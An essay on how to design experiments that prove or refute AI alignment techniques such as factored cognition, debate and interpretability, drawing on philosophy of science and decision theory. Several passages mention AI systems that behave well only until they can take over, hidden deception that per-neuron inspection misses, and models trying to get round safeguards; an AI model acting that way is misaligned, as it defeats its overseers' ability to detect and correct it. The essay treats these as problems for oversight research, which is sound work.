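# Existence-proof experiments and falsification experiments in AI alignment research

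## Two ways to test an alignment technique

AI alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. Researchers propose techniques for training these systems, supervising them or examining their inner workings, and can test whether a technique works with two kinds of experiment. In an existence-proof experiment, success would show that the technique can work, but failure would leave the question largely open. In a falsification experiment, failing the test would show that the technique does not work or that a stated claim about it is false.

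The distinction appears in a short reader comment on Rafael Harth's *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition* (2020). Factored cognition means solving a hard task by splitting it into small pieces, each done by someone who sees little of the whole. The commenter wrote that Ought, a research group that studied factored cognition, had historically tried things that, if successful, "would allow us to build a safety story", meaning an argument that some way of building AI systems would keep them safe. Ought had not, in the commenter's view, chosen the kind of test that, "if it fails, implies that factored cognition would not work out". The commenter added that this was why Ought talked about tasks as demanding as solving the hardest exercise in a textbook.

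The commenter was very probably Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. The commenter also posted a draft summary of Harth's series for the Alignment Newsletter, and Shah has said that he writes summaries for it, though other people contributed too. The remark may come from early 2021, because the draft covers the conclusions of the whole series and LessWrong's *Factored Cognition* page dates the last post to 24 January 2021.

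In both definitions, "failure" refers to the technique. A falsification experiment in which the technique fails can be an excellent piece of research.

### An example: checking code in pieces

Suppose a team has one month to find out whether non-experts can check expert code by splitting up the work. Each person would look at a small part of a program, answer a narrow question about it and pass the answer on. Ought's *Progress update October 2019* (2019) announced a similar choice of subject, a switch from breaking down tasks to breaking down the evaluation of expert work.

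The team could spend the month trying to make the method succeed once. It recruits forty people who have taken one introductory programming course and tries out ways of dividing programs among them, rewriting instructions that people misunderstand and making the pieces smaller when they are too large. In the last week it freezes the procedure and tests it on forty new programs, half of which contain a security flaw that an expert has hidden. If the group picks out the flawed programs about as well as an experienced reviewer, the team has an existence proof and a procedure that other people can copy. If the group does no better than guessing, the result is only weak evidence against the method, because the instructions may still have been poor or a month may have been too short to find the right way of dividing a program.

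The team could instead run a necessary-condition test, a falsification experiment on something that must be true for any version of the technique to work. However the team divides a program, a non-expert must eventually judge whether a small piece does what it should. So the team tests that step alone, under much easier conditions than real use would offer. Experts divide the programs and accurately describe what each piece should do. Participants get an hour for ten lines of code and a bonus for right answers. If they still can't tell correct pieces from faulty ones, a better way of dividing programs is unlikely to make the method work, at least for these people and this kind of code.

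If the participants pass, the method has survived the test, but the team still knows little about whether the whole method works. Non-experts may be unable to divide a program into pieces. Small errors may also add up. If a program comes in 50 pieces, and each judgement is right 95 per cent of the time independently of the others, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. Some flaws are also not contained in any single piece, because two functions that are harmless separately can be unsafe together.

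Expert help undermines a success in an existence-proof experiment, because a sceptic can say that the experts did the hard part. In a falsification experiment, it makes a failure more convincing, because the technique failed despite that help. A team that has not decided which experiment it is running can easily give so much help that a success would be unconvincing, but not enough to make a failure convincing.

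A weak point of a falsification experiment is the claim that the tested step is necessary. An essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, summarized in the Alignment Newsletter, gives the example of someone who thought aeroplanes were far off because nobody understood how birds stay up so long without flapping. That prediction would have been wrong, because engineers did not need to understand this to build aeroplanes. In the code example, non-experts might manage without reading any code, by running each piece on sample inputs and judging only the outputs. The team would then have refuted one version of the method but not this one.

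### Alignment and the problem of oversight

Developers train many AI systems partly by rewarding outputs that people rate highly, and these ratings are only as reliable as the raters' ability to tell good work from bad. This is a minor problem for a summary of a news story, but a serious one for a long program or technical plan that the rater cannot follow, because training then favours work that looks right over work that is right. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly.

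Some critics doubt that checking outputs can ever be enough. The essay *How could we know that an AGI system will have good consequences?* calls alignment approaches that rely heavily on such checks "doomed". In its example, a human reviewer receives a plan as an enormous string of motor commands. The decoded string describes how to make DNA strands that supposedly code for a protein factory, which could in turn build a general-purpose nanofactory. A reviewer would struggle to confirm any of this by inspection.

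Good behaviour is ambiguous evidence of alignment, even when people can check it. Shah, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, says a core safety question is whether a system behaves well because it is aligned, or because it is pursuing intermediate goals useful for almost any aim until it can take over. Shah notes that it was never an option to test this directly by running the system until it could easily take over and seeing whether it does. Researchers have to use proxies with lower stakes, often over shorter periods, and they need an argument that connects each proxy to the situation they are worried about.

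**Amplification** means making a weak but trusted overseer stronger by letting it delegate subquestions to copies or assistants, then training a model on the result. Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains the idea with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer, which is enough to look up facts and do calculations but not to learn an unfamiliar field of physics. In what Ought calls a one-step amplification, the person can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who each have 15 minutes by their own clock but run so fast that their answers arrive immediately. If every copy can call on 100 more, there are 10,100 assistants after two steps and just over a million after three. Nobody can hire that many people, so the plan is to record how people handle the small tasks, train a model to imitate them, and apply the model repeatedly. This is a central part of Iterated Distillation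 and Amplification, an approach to alignment by the researcher Paul Christiano, where "distillation" is the training step. The approach depends on factored cognition, which means splitting a task into small pieces that can be handled separately. If some important tasks can't be split this way, adding assistants won't help with them.

**Debate** is an oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. *AI Safety via Debate*, by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, sets out the method. In the version Sam Bowman described in his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a human judge must choose between two possible answers to a question. The researcher Beth Barnes said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the aim is for the overseer to know everything the model knows and therefore be able to supervise it adequately. She presented debate as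 a fairly efficient way to achieve this.

In Harth's idealised version of debate, one debater gives an answer and a list of statements that together imply it. The opponent picks a statement to challenge, the debater breaks that statement down the same way, and they continue until they reach one that the judge can assess unaided. The judge accepts the answer only if confident that this last statement is true. With three statements at each stage and ten stages, the full argument ends in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 statements, and the judge examines only one of them. Under perfect play the honest answer wins, provided that every question has a correct answer whose supporting argument ends entirely in statements the judge can verify. Experiments must test whether real questions meet that condition and whether real debaters play well enough.

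**Interpretability** research tries to work out how a model produces its outputs by studying its internal activity. It could provide evidence that behaviour alone cannot, for instance by distinguishing an honest model from one that is waiting for an opportunity to misbehave. It is hard to know which parts to examine and how to combine the findings. As a warning, ARC (the Alignment Research Center) describes a deliberately bad method that examines a network one neuron at a time and concludes that the network contains no deception, because no single neuron can be deceptive. The method fails because deception, like the rest of a model's thinking, arises from how components interact. The non-experts who check code face much the same problem with flaws that span two functions.

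### Three things the distinction is not

Whether a researcher runs an existence-proof experiment or a falsification experiment need not depend on whether they believe in the technique. The person who commented on Ought, for example, thought that amplification might well work, but did not expect a small number of people to solve hard textbook exercises without additional tricks. Amplification aims to approximate a tree of perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ people (about 10³⁰), a size the commenter estimated it would reach after 99 rounds of perfect distillation. An experiment with a few dozen volunteers is so much smaller that its failure would be little reason for a believer to give up on amplification. Believers may have the most to gain from a good falsification experiment, because an early refutation would save them years of work.

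Both theory and experiment can aim to show that something is possible or that it fails. Harth contrasted his own approach, which relied on mathematics and reflection on how people think, with Ought's mainly experimental work. The argument that honesty wins an idealised debate is a theoretical demonstration of possibility, under stated assumptions. Theory can also refute a proposal, since a counterexample may be found before anyone runs an experiment. Harth's reasoning left him moderately optimistic about debate but inclined to doubt that pure delegation among humans could reach superhuman ability, because people would struggle to find good ways to split up a problem.

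The design of an experiment also doesn't determine whether the finding is positive or negative. An interpretability study by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, summarised in the Alignment Newsletter, produced both positive and negative findings. The researchers registered their predictions in advance, then asked participants to estimate house prices with the help of a statistical model. Participants saw either all eight features of a house or only the two most important, and some could also see how the model weighted each feature. As predicted, people who saw the weights of just two features were best at anticipating the model's output. Another prediction failed because neither seeing the weights nor the number of features significantly affected how far people departed from the model's estimate. This is a null result, meaning an experiment that finds no effect or in which the technique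 does not succeed. Because the researchers had committed to their prediction beforehand and had a fairly large sample, the result is much stronger evidence against it than a null result from the imaginary team's month of tinkering would be.

The study also found that people who could see how the model worked were less likely to correct its bad estimates for unusual houses. This finding matters to anyone who thinks transparency protects against a model's mistakes, whether or not the registered predictions were correct.

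### Decisions that depend on the results

One convincing demonstration of a new idea can justify funding a larger programme, because it gives other researchers something definite to improve. It may still be worth running a quick test of a necessary condition first. In the code example, that test might take a week, and a clear failure would free the other three weeks.

Deciding to drop a technique requires different evidence. A run of unsuccessful demonstrations rarely gives a clear reason to stop, and people outside the project may be unable to tell whether the idea was wrong or the attempt was too small. Ought's work left at least one informed reader in that position. In a comment on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), Wei Dai wrote that the experiments did not seem "very conclusive". He asked what had happened to the further experiments Ought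 had discussed, and what this implied for alignment schemes based on factored cognition. Ought moved on to forecasting tools and then to an AI research assistant.

Developers who want to rely on a technique in deployment need it to work on nearly every occasion that matters, possibly against a model that is trying to get round it, and a demonstration doesn't establish that. Suppose the non-experts catch all twenty flawed programs in the final week. Even if those programs were a random sample of the ones the group will meet later, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A company thinking of replacing its expert reviewers would do well to pay some of them to hide flaws where the group is least likely to look.

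## Stating a claim that an experiment can confirm or refute

An existential claim asserts that at least one thing of some kind exists, such as a version of a technique that works. A universal claim asserts that something holds in every case, for instance that a technique always prevents a certain failure. The claim that non-experts can check code in pieces could be either, since it might mean that at least one way of organising the work succeeds, or that a particular way of organising it never lets a flaw through.

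One success proves the claim that some version of a technique works, but no finite number of failures refutes it, because other versions remain untried. A single counterexample refutes a universal claim, but no finite number of successes proves it while other cases remain untested.

A falsification experiment can therefore count against "some version works" only with the help of a premise that covers every version. Write W(v) for "version v works" and N for a condition that the technique is supposed to need. If every version needs N, and an experiment shows that N is false, then no version works:

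∀v (W(v) → N) and ¬N, therefore ∀v ¬W(v)

In a necessary-condition test, the experiment shows that condition N does not hold. The premise that every version needs N is a universal claim, so experiments alone can't prove it and the researcher has to argue for it. In the code example, the premise was that someone must read each piece, and it was false because people could run the pieces instead.

### Popper's asymmetry

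In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1959) based his account of science on this difference. Observations of individual things cannot prove a universal statement, but they can contradict one. However many black ravens someone sees, the next may be white, and that one raven would refute "all ravens are black". Popper therefore proposed that a theory belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation would refute it. He compared laws of nature to prohibitions. The conservation of energy, for example, amounts to the claim that there is no perpetual motion machine, so building one would refute it.

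Popper classed purely existential statements as non-empirical or "metaphysical" because no observation can contradict them. Nobody can refute "there are white ravens", for example, because that would require searching the whole world, past and future. He rejected the rival view that a statement is meaningful only if someone could in principle verify it, partly because, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, that test would count "unicorns exist" as scientific. He still considered existential statements meaningful and accepted that finding the thing in question would verify them.

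Engineers mostly want to know whether something can work, and Popper's discussion of the element hafnium suggests how they can make a claim of that kind falsifiable. Chemists had reason to think that an element with atomic number 72 existed, but their searches failed until Niels Bohr used his theory of the atom to predict several of its properties. Unlike the bare claim that the element existed, Bohr's theory gave chemists a way to look for it and could be undermined by a failed search. Similarly, the claim that "some version of debate works" is more useful when it comes with an explanation of why debate should work, because the explanation implies which questions and judges to try.

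### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026 a counterexample refuted the Jacobian conjecture, a famous universal claim about polynomial maps. These maps use only addition, subtraction and multiplication to turn n complex numbers into n others. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant shows whether such a map is reversible close to a given point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible, so two different inputs never produce the same output.

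The mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions on 20 July, crediting the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it with the proof-checking program Isabelle in an entry dated the same day. Terence Tao set out the example in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0):

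(0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2)

Anyone can check this by hand. The third output of the map is 2z₁ − 3z₁²z₂ − z₁³z₃. It equals 0 at the first point, 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 at the second, and −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 at the third. The other two outputs take a few more lines to check.

Tao called the verification "extremely quick" but thought that brute force would be highly unlikely to find such a map. In a typical map of this degree, the determinant has more than a thousand terms that vary from point to point, and here they must all cancel. Mathematicians had gone decades without finding a counterexample, but that did not prove the conjecture. A safety team that has searched for a year without finding an input that defeats its safeguard is in much the same position as mathematicians were before July 2026.

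The counterexample refutes the conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is easy to prove in one dimension and remains open in two. A refutation applies to the claim as stated, and a narrower claim may survive. The counterexample also proves an existential claim, that some polynomial map is reversible near every point but not as a whole. An alignment researcher who finds one input that defeats a safeguard has likewise proved that such inputs exist.

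### The Factored Cognition Hypothesis

Many claims in alignment are neither purely existential nor purely universal. Ought left open which tasks, "if any", factored cognition could not handle. Harth's *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* (2020) states the Factored Cognition Hypothesis informally: each question breaks down into easier subquestions whose answers settle it. The guide describes the hope that repeated splitting ends in questions a smart person can answer in 15 minutes. A wording closer to what an experiment could test is that any cognitive task splits into self-contained ten-minute pieces, where "self-contained" means that someone can do the piece without knowing about the larger task.

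The hypothesis has the form "for every task there is a way of splitting it that solves it", or ∀t ∃d S(t, d), where S(t, d) means that split d solves task t. Solving one task does not prove the hypothesis, because other tasks remain, and failing at one does not refute it, because someone may yet find a better split. Neither kind of experiment can therefore confirm or refute the hypothesis as it stands.

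A researcher can make it testable by bounding it, which means fixing in advance what the claim covers and what would count as success.

"Any cognitive task" includes writing a novel, which has no answer key, so the researcher first needs to define a class of tasks with checkable answers and a rule for drawing tasks from it. Otherwise, supporters can dismiss failures as untypical, and critics can pick the tasks most likely to produce failures.

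The claim should also specify whether the participants are people or models and who does the splitting. This matters because people may miss a good split that AI debaters would find, as Harth's guide points out.

Without a limit on the budget, the hypothesis can be true but useless. In the guide's example, an unlimited tree of people could play chess perfectly by assigning each possible continuation of the game to a different person, but nobody could build such a tree or train a model to match it. The budget should also limit how much each person may pass on, because someone who receives ten pages of notes could spend the whole ten minutes reading them.

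The last two bounds are an acceptable error rate and a baseline. A group that answers 70 per cent of questions correctly has done well if one person with the same total time gets 50 per cent, and badly if that person gets 90. Comparing the group with one person who has only ten minutes would instead test whether splitting the work adds anything.

### Three versions that could fail

For programming, the claim could be that a team given six months and 1,000 hours of programmers' time can find a procedure by which people working for ten minutes each solve at least 10 of 20 new problems. A good programmer can solve each problem alone in about an hour. Each person may pass on one page of notes, and each problem gets at most 60 turns. The team can change the procedure as often as it likes before the final test.

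A final score of 9 or lower refutes this claim. It does not show that no such procedure exists, because the claim concerned only what this team could find in six months. That narrower claim may still be the one that matters to a funder deciding whether to pay for another six months.

For reading comprehension, the researcher could test one fixed procedure against a baseline. The claim might be that 24 people, each reading part of a long contract for ten minutes, score no more than five percentage points below one person who has four hours when answering questions about it. Both arrangements use 240 minutes of work. The test would use 300 questions whose answers lawyers have already agreed on. The claim is refuted if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the group's shortfall lies above five points. A shortfall of six points with an interval from one to eleven would leave the matter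 undecided.

The third version uses 50 solved exercises from a university physics textbook. A physicist gets a week to rewrite each solution as a chain of small steps. The claim is that, for every exercise, the physicist can write steps that non-physicists can each check in ten minutes, seeing only that step and a page of definitions. For each step, at least 90 per cent of the checkers must accept the correct version, and at least 90 per cent must reject a faulty version that another physicist has written. A single exercise refutes the claim if, after the week, one of its steps misses either threshold and does so again with a new group of checkers. As in the code example, a failure is harder to blame on poor splitting because an expert split the solution.

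The second group of checkers is needed because one odd result is not enough to refute a claim. Popper held that researchers should treat a theory as refuted only when they have found a reproducible effect that contradicts it. He suggested that a report of a family of white ravens at the New York zoo would be enough to refute "all ravens are black", because other people could go and see them.

Limiting the claim to 50 exercises also makes it provable. Popper distinguished laws that hold everywhere from statements about a finite group, such as the claim that no human now alive is more than eight feet tall, which someone could in principle check by measuring everybody. If the checkers manage every step of all 50 exercises, they have established the physics claim, apart from measurement errors. A researcher who wants to apply the result to a 51st exercise needs a separate reason to think that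 it resembles the others.

### When a failed test has another explanation

Suppose that the checkers fail. A supporter of factored cognition might reply that the definitions were badly written, the checkers were bored or the faulty steps were ambiguous. Any of these could be true. The prediction followed from the hypothesis H only with the help of auxiliary assumptions, A₁ to Aₙ, about the materials, the participants and the scoring:

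(H and A₁ and … and Aₙ) → success

If success does not follow, at least one item in the brackets is false, but we cannot tell which by logic alone. This is the Duhem–Quine objection, which the physicist Pierre Duhem raised about physics experiments in the early twentieth century and the philosopher W. V. Quine later extended to knowledge in general.

Astronomers have blamed auxiliary assumptions both rightly and wrongly. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, they kept Newton's law of gravity and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846 they found Neptune close to the predicted position. Mercury's orbit also deviated, and astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, which turned out not to exist. General relativity, which replaced Newton's theory, explained the deviation.

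Popper accepted that a failed prediction counts against the whole system that produced it, and that a determined defender can always save a theory by adding an assumption, changing a definition, or questioning the competence of the experimenter or the theorist. A supporter of factored cognition could use any of these defenses, for example by deciding after the physics test that the troublesome step had never been "self-contained". Popper therefore proposed rules for researchers. They may add an assumption if it makes the theory easier to refute, and if they change a definition, they must test the theory again as though it were new.

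After a disappointing result, a supporter of the hypothesis might say that the checkers needed more practice. If the supporter adds that 20 hours of practice will bring accuracy above 90 per cent, an experiment can test that new claim. But if the supporter would accept no amount of practice as enough, no result could refute the hypothesis.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague at the London School of Economics, was more tolerant of such defences. He thought scientists work in long research programmes, each with a "hard core" of ideas that they agree not to give up and a "protective belt" of assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. In factored cognition, the core might be that people can solve hard problems by dividing them up. The belt would include the ten-minute limit, the software and the participants' skill.

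Lakatos thought it reasonable to protect the core for some time, because a young programme nearly always faces results it can't yet explain. He judged a programme by its record over a series of changes. A programme is progressive if the changes lead to new predictions and some of these come true, as happened with Neptune, and degenerating if the changes only explain away failures after the event. This is a fair standard for people who are still developing a technique. Its drawback for their funders is that Lakatos gave no point at which a degenerating programme must stop, and some recover.

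The philosopher Deborah Mayo offers a more practical reply to Duhem and Quine. She argues that a result supports a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one it would very probably have failed if it were false. Suppose that non-experts catch 18 of 20 hidden flaws. If their true detection rate were 70 per cent, they would catch at least 18 only about 4 per cent of the time, so the claim "better than 70 per cent" has passed a fairly severe test. If the true rate were 85 per cent, they would catch at least 18 about 40 per cent of the time, so the same result is poor evidence for "better than 85 per cent".

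Researchers should also check that the experiment would have revealed other causes of failure before they attribute a failure to the hypothesis. In the physics experiment, they could give the checkers some easy steps from school arithmetic, in the same format and with the same time limit. Poor results on these steps would suggest a problem with the instructions or bored participants. Other physicists could look for ambiguities in the faulty steps, and a few checkers could have an hour instead of ten minutes. If the materials pass these checks and the checkers succeed with an hour but not with ten minutes, the time limit probably caused the failure. A split that works with one-hour pieces may still be useful, but it would not confirm the claim, which specified ten-minute pieces.

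Under Mayo's approach, a critic who blames an auxiliary assumption should say which one, and the team can often test it. The logical problem remains, because researchers can only check the assumptions they think of. A team that plans these checks beforehand will learn much more from a failure than one that has to guess at the cause afterwards.

### Claims about systems that do not exist yet

Some alignment researchers argue that their field can't simply adopt the usual tests of science and engineering. Scientists compare a theory's predictions with the thing it describes, and engineers try a design, see how it fails and correct it. Both need access to what they are testing, but alignment researchers don't have access to the future systems that worry them most. They therefore need an argument that results from today's models also apply to those systems.

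Theoretical computer scientists often show that a problem is hard by showing that a solution to it would also solve a second problem already known to be hard. If the easier problem has no solution, neither does the harder one. Someone looking for an impossibility result should therefore study the easiest version of a problem for which the result still holds. For the same reason, a falsification experiment gives the technique it tests generous help.

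The argument works only if the tested version is easier than the real case. In the physics experiment, an expert splits a known solution into steps, which looks easier than splitting an unsolved problem. But a future AI system might be better than any physicist at finding steps that a non-physicist can check, which would make the experiment harder than the real case in that respect. To draw a conclusion about future systems, a researcher has to state this comparison as a separate claim, so that critics can dispute it without disputing the experiment.

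## Estimating what a result is worth before running the experiment

An experiment takes time and money, and its designers can estimate beforehand whether the result would be worth it. They need to know how probable the claim is now, how probable each result would be if the claim were true or false, and which choice depends on the claim.

The team that wants non-experts to check code in pieces now uses "the method works" to mean that six more months of work would produce a procedure that lets non-experts identify flawed programs about as well as an experienced reviewer. The team gives this claim a probability of 0.3 and is considering two experiments.

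Test E is the month-long existence-proof experiment. The team puts the chance of success at only 0.20 even if the method works, because a month may be too short. If the method doesn't work, the team puts the chance at 0.01, because the test could still succeed through luck or because the hidden flaws were unusually easy.

Test F is the week-long test of a necessary condition for the method, that non-experts can judge ten lines of code. If the method works, they should pass with probability 0.95, which allows for a small chance that the test is run badly. If the method doesn't work, they might still pass, with probability 0.40, because it may fail for a different reason.

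### Revising a probability after a result

Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a claim after a result. It is simplest in odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. For a claim H and a result r:

P(H | r) / P(not H | r) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(r | H) / P(r | not H)]

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, or how much more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. A probability of 0.3 means odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying by each likelihood ratio gives:

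| Result | Chance of this result | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E succeeds | 0.067 | 20 | 8.57 | 0.90 |
| E fails | 0.933 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| F passed | 0.565 | 2.4 | 1.02 | 0.50 |
| F failed | 0.435 | 0.083 | 0.036 | 0.03 |

The chance that E succeeds, for example, is 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.067.

A success in E would be very strong evidence, but E will probably fail, and a failure would barely change the team's estimate. F's strong result is a failure, which has a 44 per cent chance of happening. For either test, the two possible new probabilities, weighted by their chances, average 0.3, which is the team's starting estimate. A team that expects an experiment to make it more confident on average has made a mistake in its estimates.

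### The probability at which the choice changes

Suppose that someone must decide whether to act on the claim. Acting brings a gain G if the claim is true and a loss L if it is false, and doing nothing brings 0. At probability p, acting is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. This is positive when

p > L / (L + G)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's version, 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Replacing B with G and H with L gives L/(L + G).

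A funder and a company are waiting for the code team's results. The funder is deciding whether to pay for the next six months, with G = 100 and L = 40, so its threshold is 40/140, or about 0.29. The company is deciding whether to replace its expert reviewers. It would also gain 100 if the method works, but it would lose 300 to undetected flaws if the method doesn't, so its threshold is 300/400 = 0.75.

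At a probability of 0.3, the funder would pay and the company would keep its reviewers. A success in either test would not change the funder's decision, but a failure in either would, because it would lower the probability to 0.26 or 0.03, both below the funder's threshold of 0.29. The company would keep its reviewers after a failure in either test or a pass in F, which would raise the probability only to 0.50. Only a success in E could lead it to switch.

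### The expected value of sample information

The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the average gain from being able to decide after seeing a result instead of before. It is the standard measure of the value of information from an imperfect test:

EVSI = Σᵣ max(0, p·P(r | H)·G − (1 − p)·P(r | not H)·L) − max(0, pG − (1 − p)L)

The sum runs over the possible results, and each "max" means that the decision-maker acts only when acting is worth more than 0. *CrashGym* (2026) summarizes the idea as "The value of an experiment is the decision it changes." The paper tests AI agents that can run experiments before intervening in simulated market crashes.

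Without a test, the funder pays and expects 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 40 = 2.

If test E succeeds, the funder pays, which contributes 0.06 × 100 − 0.007 × 40 = 5.72 to the expected value. If it fails, paying would contribute 0.24 × 100 − 0.693 × 40 = −3.72, so the funder declines and gets 0. Test E raises the expected value from 2 to 5.72, so it is worth 3.72.

With test F, a pass contributes 0.285 × 100 − 0.28 × 40 = 17.3. After a failure, paying would contribute 0.015 × 100 − 0.42 × 40 = −15.3, so the funder again declines. F is worth 17.3 − 2 = 15.3, about four times as much as E.

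Without an experiment, the company would not switch, which is worth 0, because switching now would be worth 30 − 210 = −180. Switching after a success in E contributes 0.06 × 100 − 0.007 × 300 = 3.9, which is the value of E. Switching after a pass in F would contribute 28.5 − 84 = −55.5, so the company would decline to switch whatever the result of F, and F is worth nothing to it.

EVSI is never negative, because a decision-maker can ignore a result, and it never exceeds the value of learning the truth for certain. Certainty would be worth 28 to the funder and 30 to the company, so no test that costs more than that is worth running. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a framework for organisations choosing AI projects, also treats the value of perfect information as an upper bound. It recommends against a pilot whose EVSI is below its cost unless someone states an independent reason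 for it. Existence proofs can provide such a reason. A success in E leaves the team with a procedure that other people can copy, and the figures of 3.72 and 3.9 exclude the value of having it a few months early.

### Bits and decision value

Researchers can also measure what they expect to learn without mentioning any decision. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit for a claim that is as likely to be true as false, and 0 for a claim whose truth is known:

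entropy(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 that experimenters should maximise the expected fall in entropy, as *Optimal experimental design* (2024) recounts:

expected information = entropy(p) − Σᵣ P(r) × entropy(P(H | r))

The entropy at p = 0.3 is 0.881 bits. It averages 0.067 × 0.483 + 0.933 × 0.823 = 0.800 bits after test E, so E provides about 0.08 bits of information. It averages 0.565 × 1.000 + 0.435 × 0.216 = 0.659 bits after test F, so F provides about 0.22 bits. F has no value to the company, even though it is nearly three times as informative as E.

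Washburn's *Bits, Bangs, or Bucks?* gives a military example of the same mismatch. Someone must decide whether to fire at a tank that is probably an enemy's (probability 0.9) but may be friendly. Learning whether its serial number is odd or even would provide 1 bit. Learning which side it belongs to would provide only 0.469 bits, but only this information matters to the decision. The serial number is irrelevant because it concerns the wrong question. Test F does concern the right question, but its bits are still useless to the company because no result of F would bring the probability up to 0.75.

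Experiments can be ranked the same way for everybody only in special cases. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces the formal study of the value of information back at least to the statistician David Blackwell. In the early 1950s, he proved that one experiment is at least as good as another for every decision only if someone could imitate the second by adding random noise to the results of the first. The funder prefers F and the company prefers E, so neither test can be a noisy copy of the other. Bits are a reasonable substitute for a universal ranking when a result will inform many decisions that nobody can list yet, as in basic research. A team that knows who will use its result can do better by asking what that person's threshold is.

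### Changing the prior and the costs

The values depend heavily on the starting probability, called the prior:

| Prior | E, funding | F, funding | E, deployment | F, deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 15.3 | 3.9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 6.6 | 10.8 | 9.0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 32.0 |

Each test can change a given decision only within a range of priors. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) explains the two limits of this range for a doctor who suspects tuberculosis. Below the lower limit, treatment isn't justified even after a positive test, and above the upper limit, it is justified even after a negative one. In odds, the lower limit is L/G divided by the likelihood ratio of the good result, and the upper limit is L/G divided by the likelihood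 ratio of the bad result. For the funder, E can change the decision at priors from 0.02 to 0.33, and F at priors from 0.14 to 0.83. For the company, the ranges are 0.13 to 0.79 for E and 0.56 to 0.97 for F.

E is the better test for the funder if its prior is below about 0.17, and for the company if its prior is below about 0.61. Each figure is some way below that decision-maker's threshold. An existence proof is most useful to people who would otherwise say no and need strong evidence to change their minds, while a necessary-condition test is most useful to those who are inclined, or nearly inclined, to go ahead but could still be stopped.

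Including costs can change which experiment to choose. *The Value of Information in Retrospect* (2018) states that data are worth collecting only if their EVSI exceeds their cost. Suppose that a week of the team's time costs 1 unit, so that E costs 4 and F costs 1. The funder should buy F, which would bring a net gain of 14.3, and not E, which would lose 0.28. For the company, E alone would lose 0.1 and F alone would lose 1, so neither seems worth running.

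But the company could run F first and go on to E only if the participants pass. If the two results are independent given whether the method works, both tests succeed with probability 0.057 + 0.0028, and switching then contributes 5.7 − 0.84 = 4.86. The expected cost is 1 + 0.565 × 4 = 3.26, so the plan gains 1.6, although each test alone loses money. Running F first helps because the company avoids the expensive month of E 44 per cent of the time, and because a later success in E is more convincing.

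In 1981, the economists Roberts and Weitzman gave a general rule for staged projects. As *Sequential Search with Planning* (2026) summarises it, a project should continue when the expected value of the information from the next stage exceeds the cost of that stage. After a pass in F, test E is worth 8.6 to the company and costs 4, so the company should continue. After a failure in F, test E is worth nothing, and the company should stop.

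### Which test to run first

In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2018) recommends that when every part of a project must succeed, researchers start with whichever part provides the most information per unit of time. Researchers tempted to do the easy parts first may later meet an obstacle in the hard part that makes the earlier work useless. The most informative part isn't always the hardest, though. A long calculation may be hard but almost certain to work, so it's better to first try a short, unfamiliar step that could show within an afternoon that the project will fail.

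Suppose a project needs two tasks to succeed. The easy one takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, while the hard one takes four hours and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. If the first task fails, there is no need to do the second. Doing the easy task first therefore saves an average of 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes, while doing the hard task first saves an average of 0.6 × 30 = 18 minutes, so the easy task should come first.

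The second way assumes that a failure can show itself at any moment during a task instead of only at the end. A task with success probability s and length t then has a failure rate of

λ = −ln(s) / t

and the task with the highest rate should come first. The easy task has a rate of about 0.0035 per minute and the hard one about 0.0038, which reverses the order. Steinhardt thinks both assumptions are probably somewhat wrong in practice. When they disagree over so small a difference, the order hardly matters.

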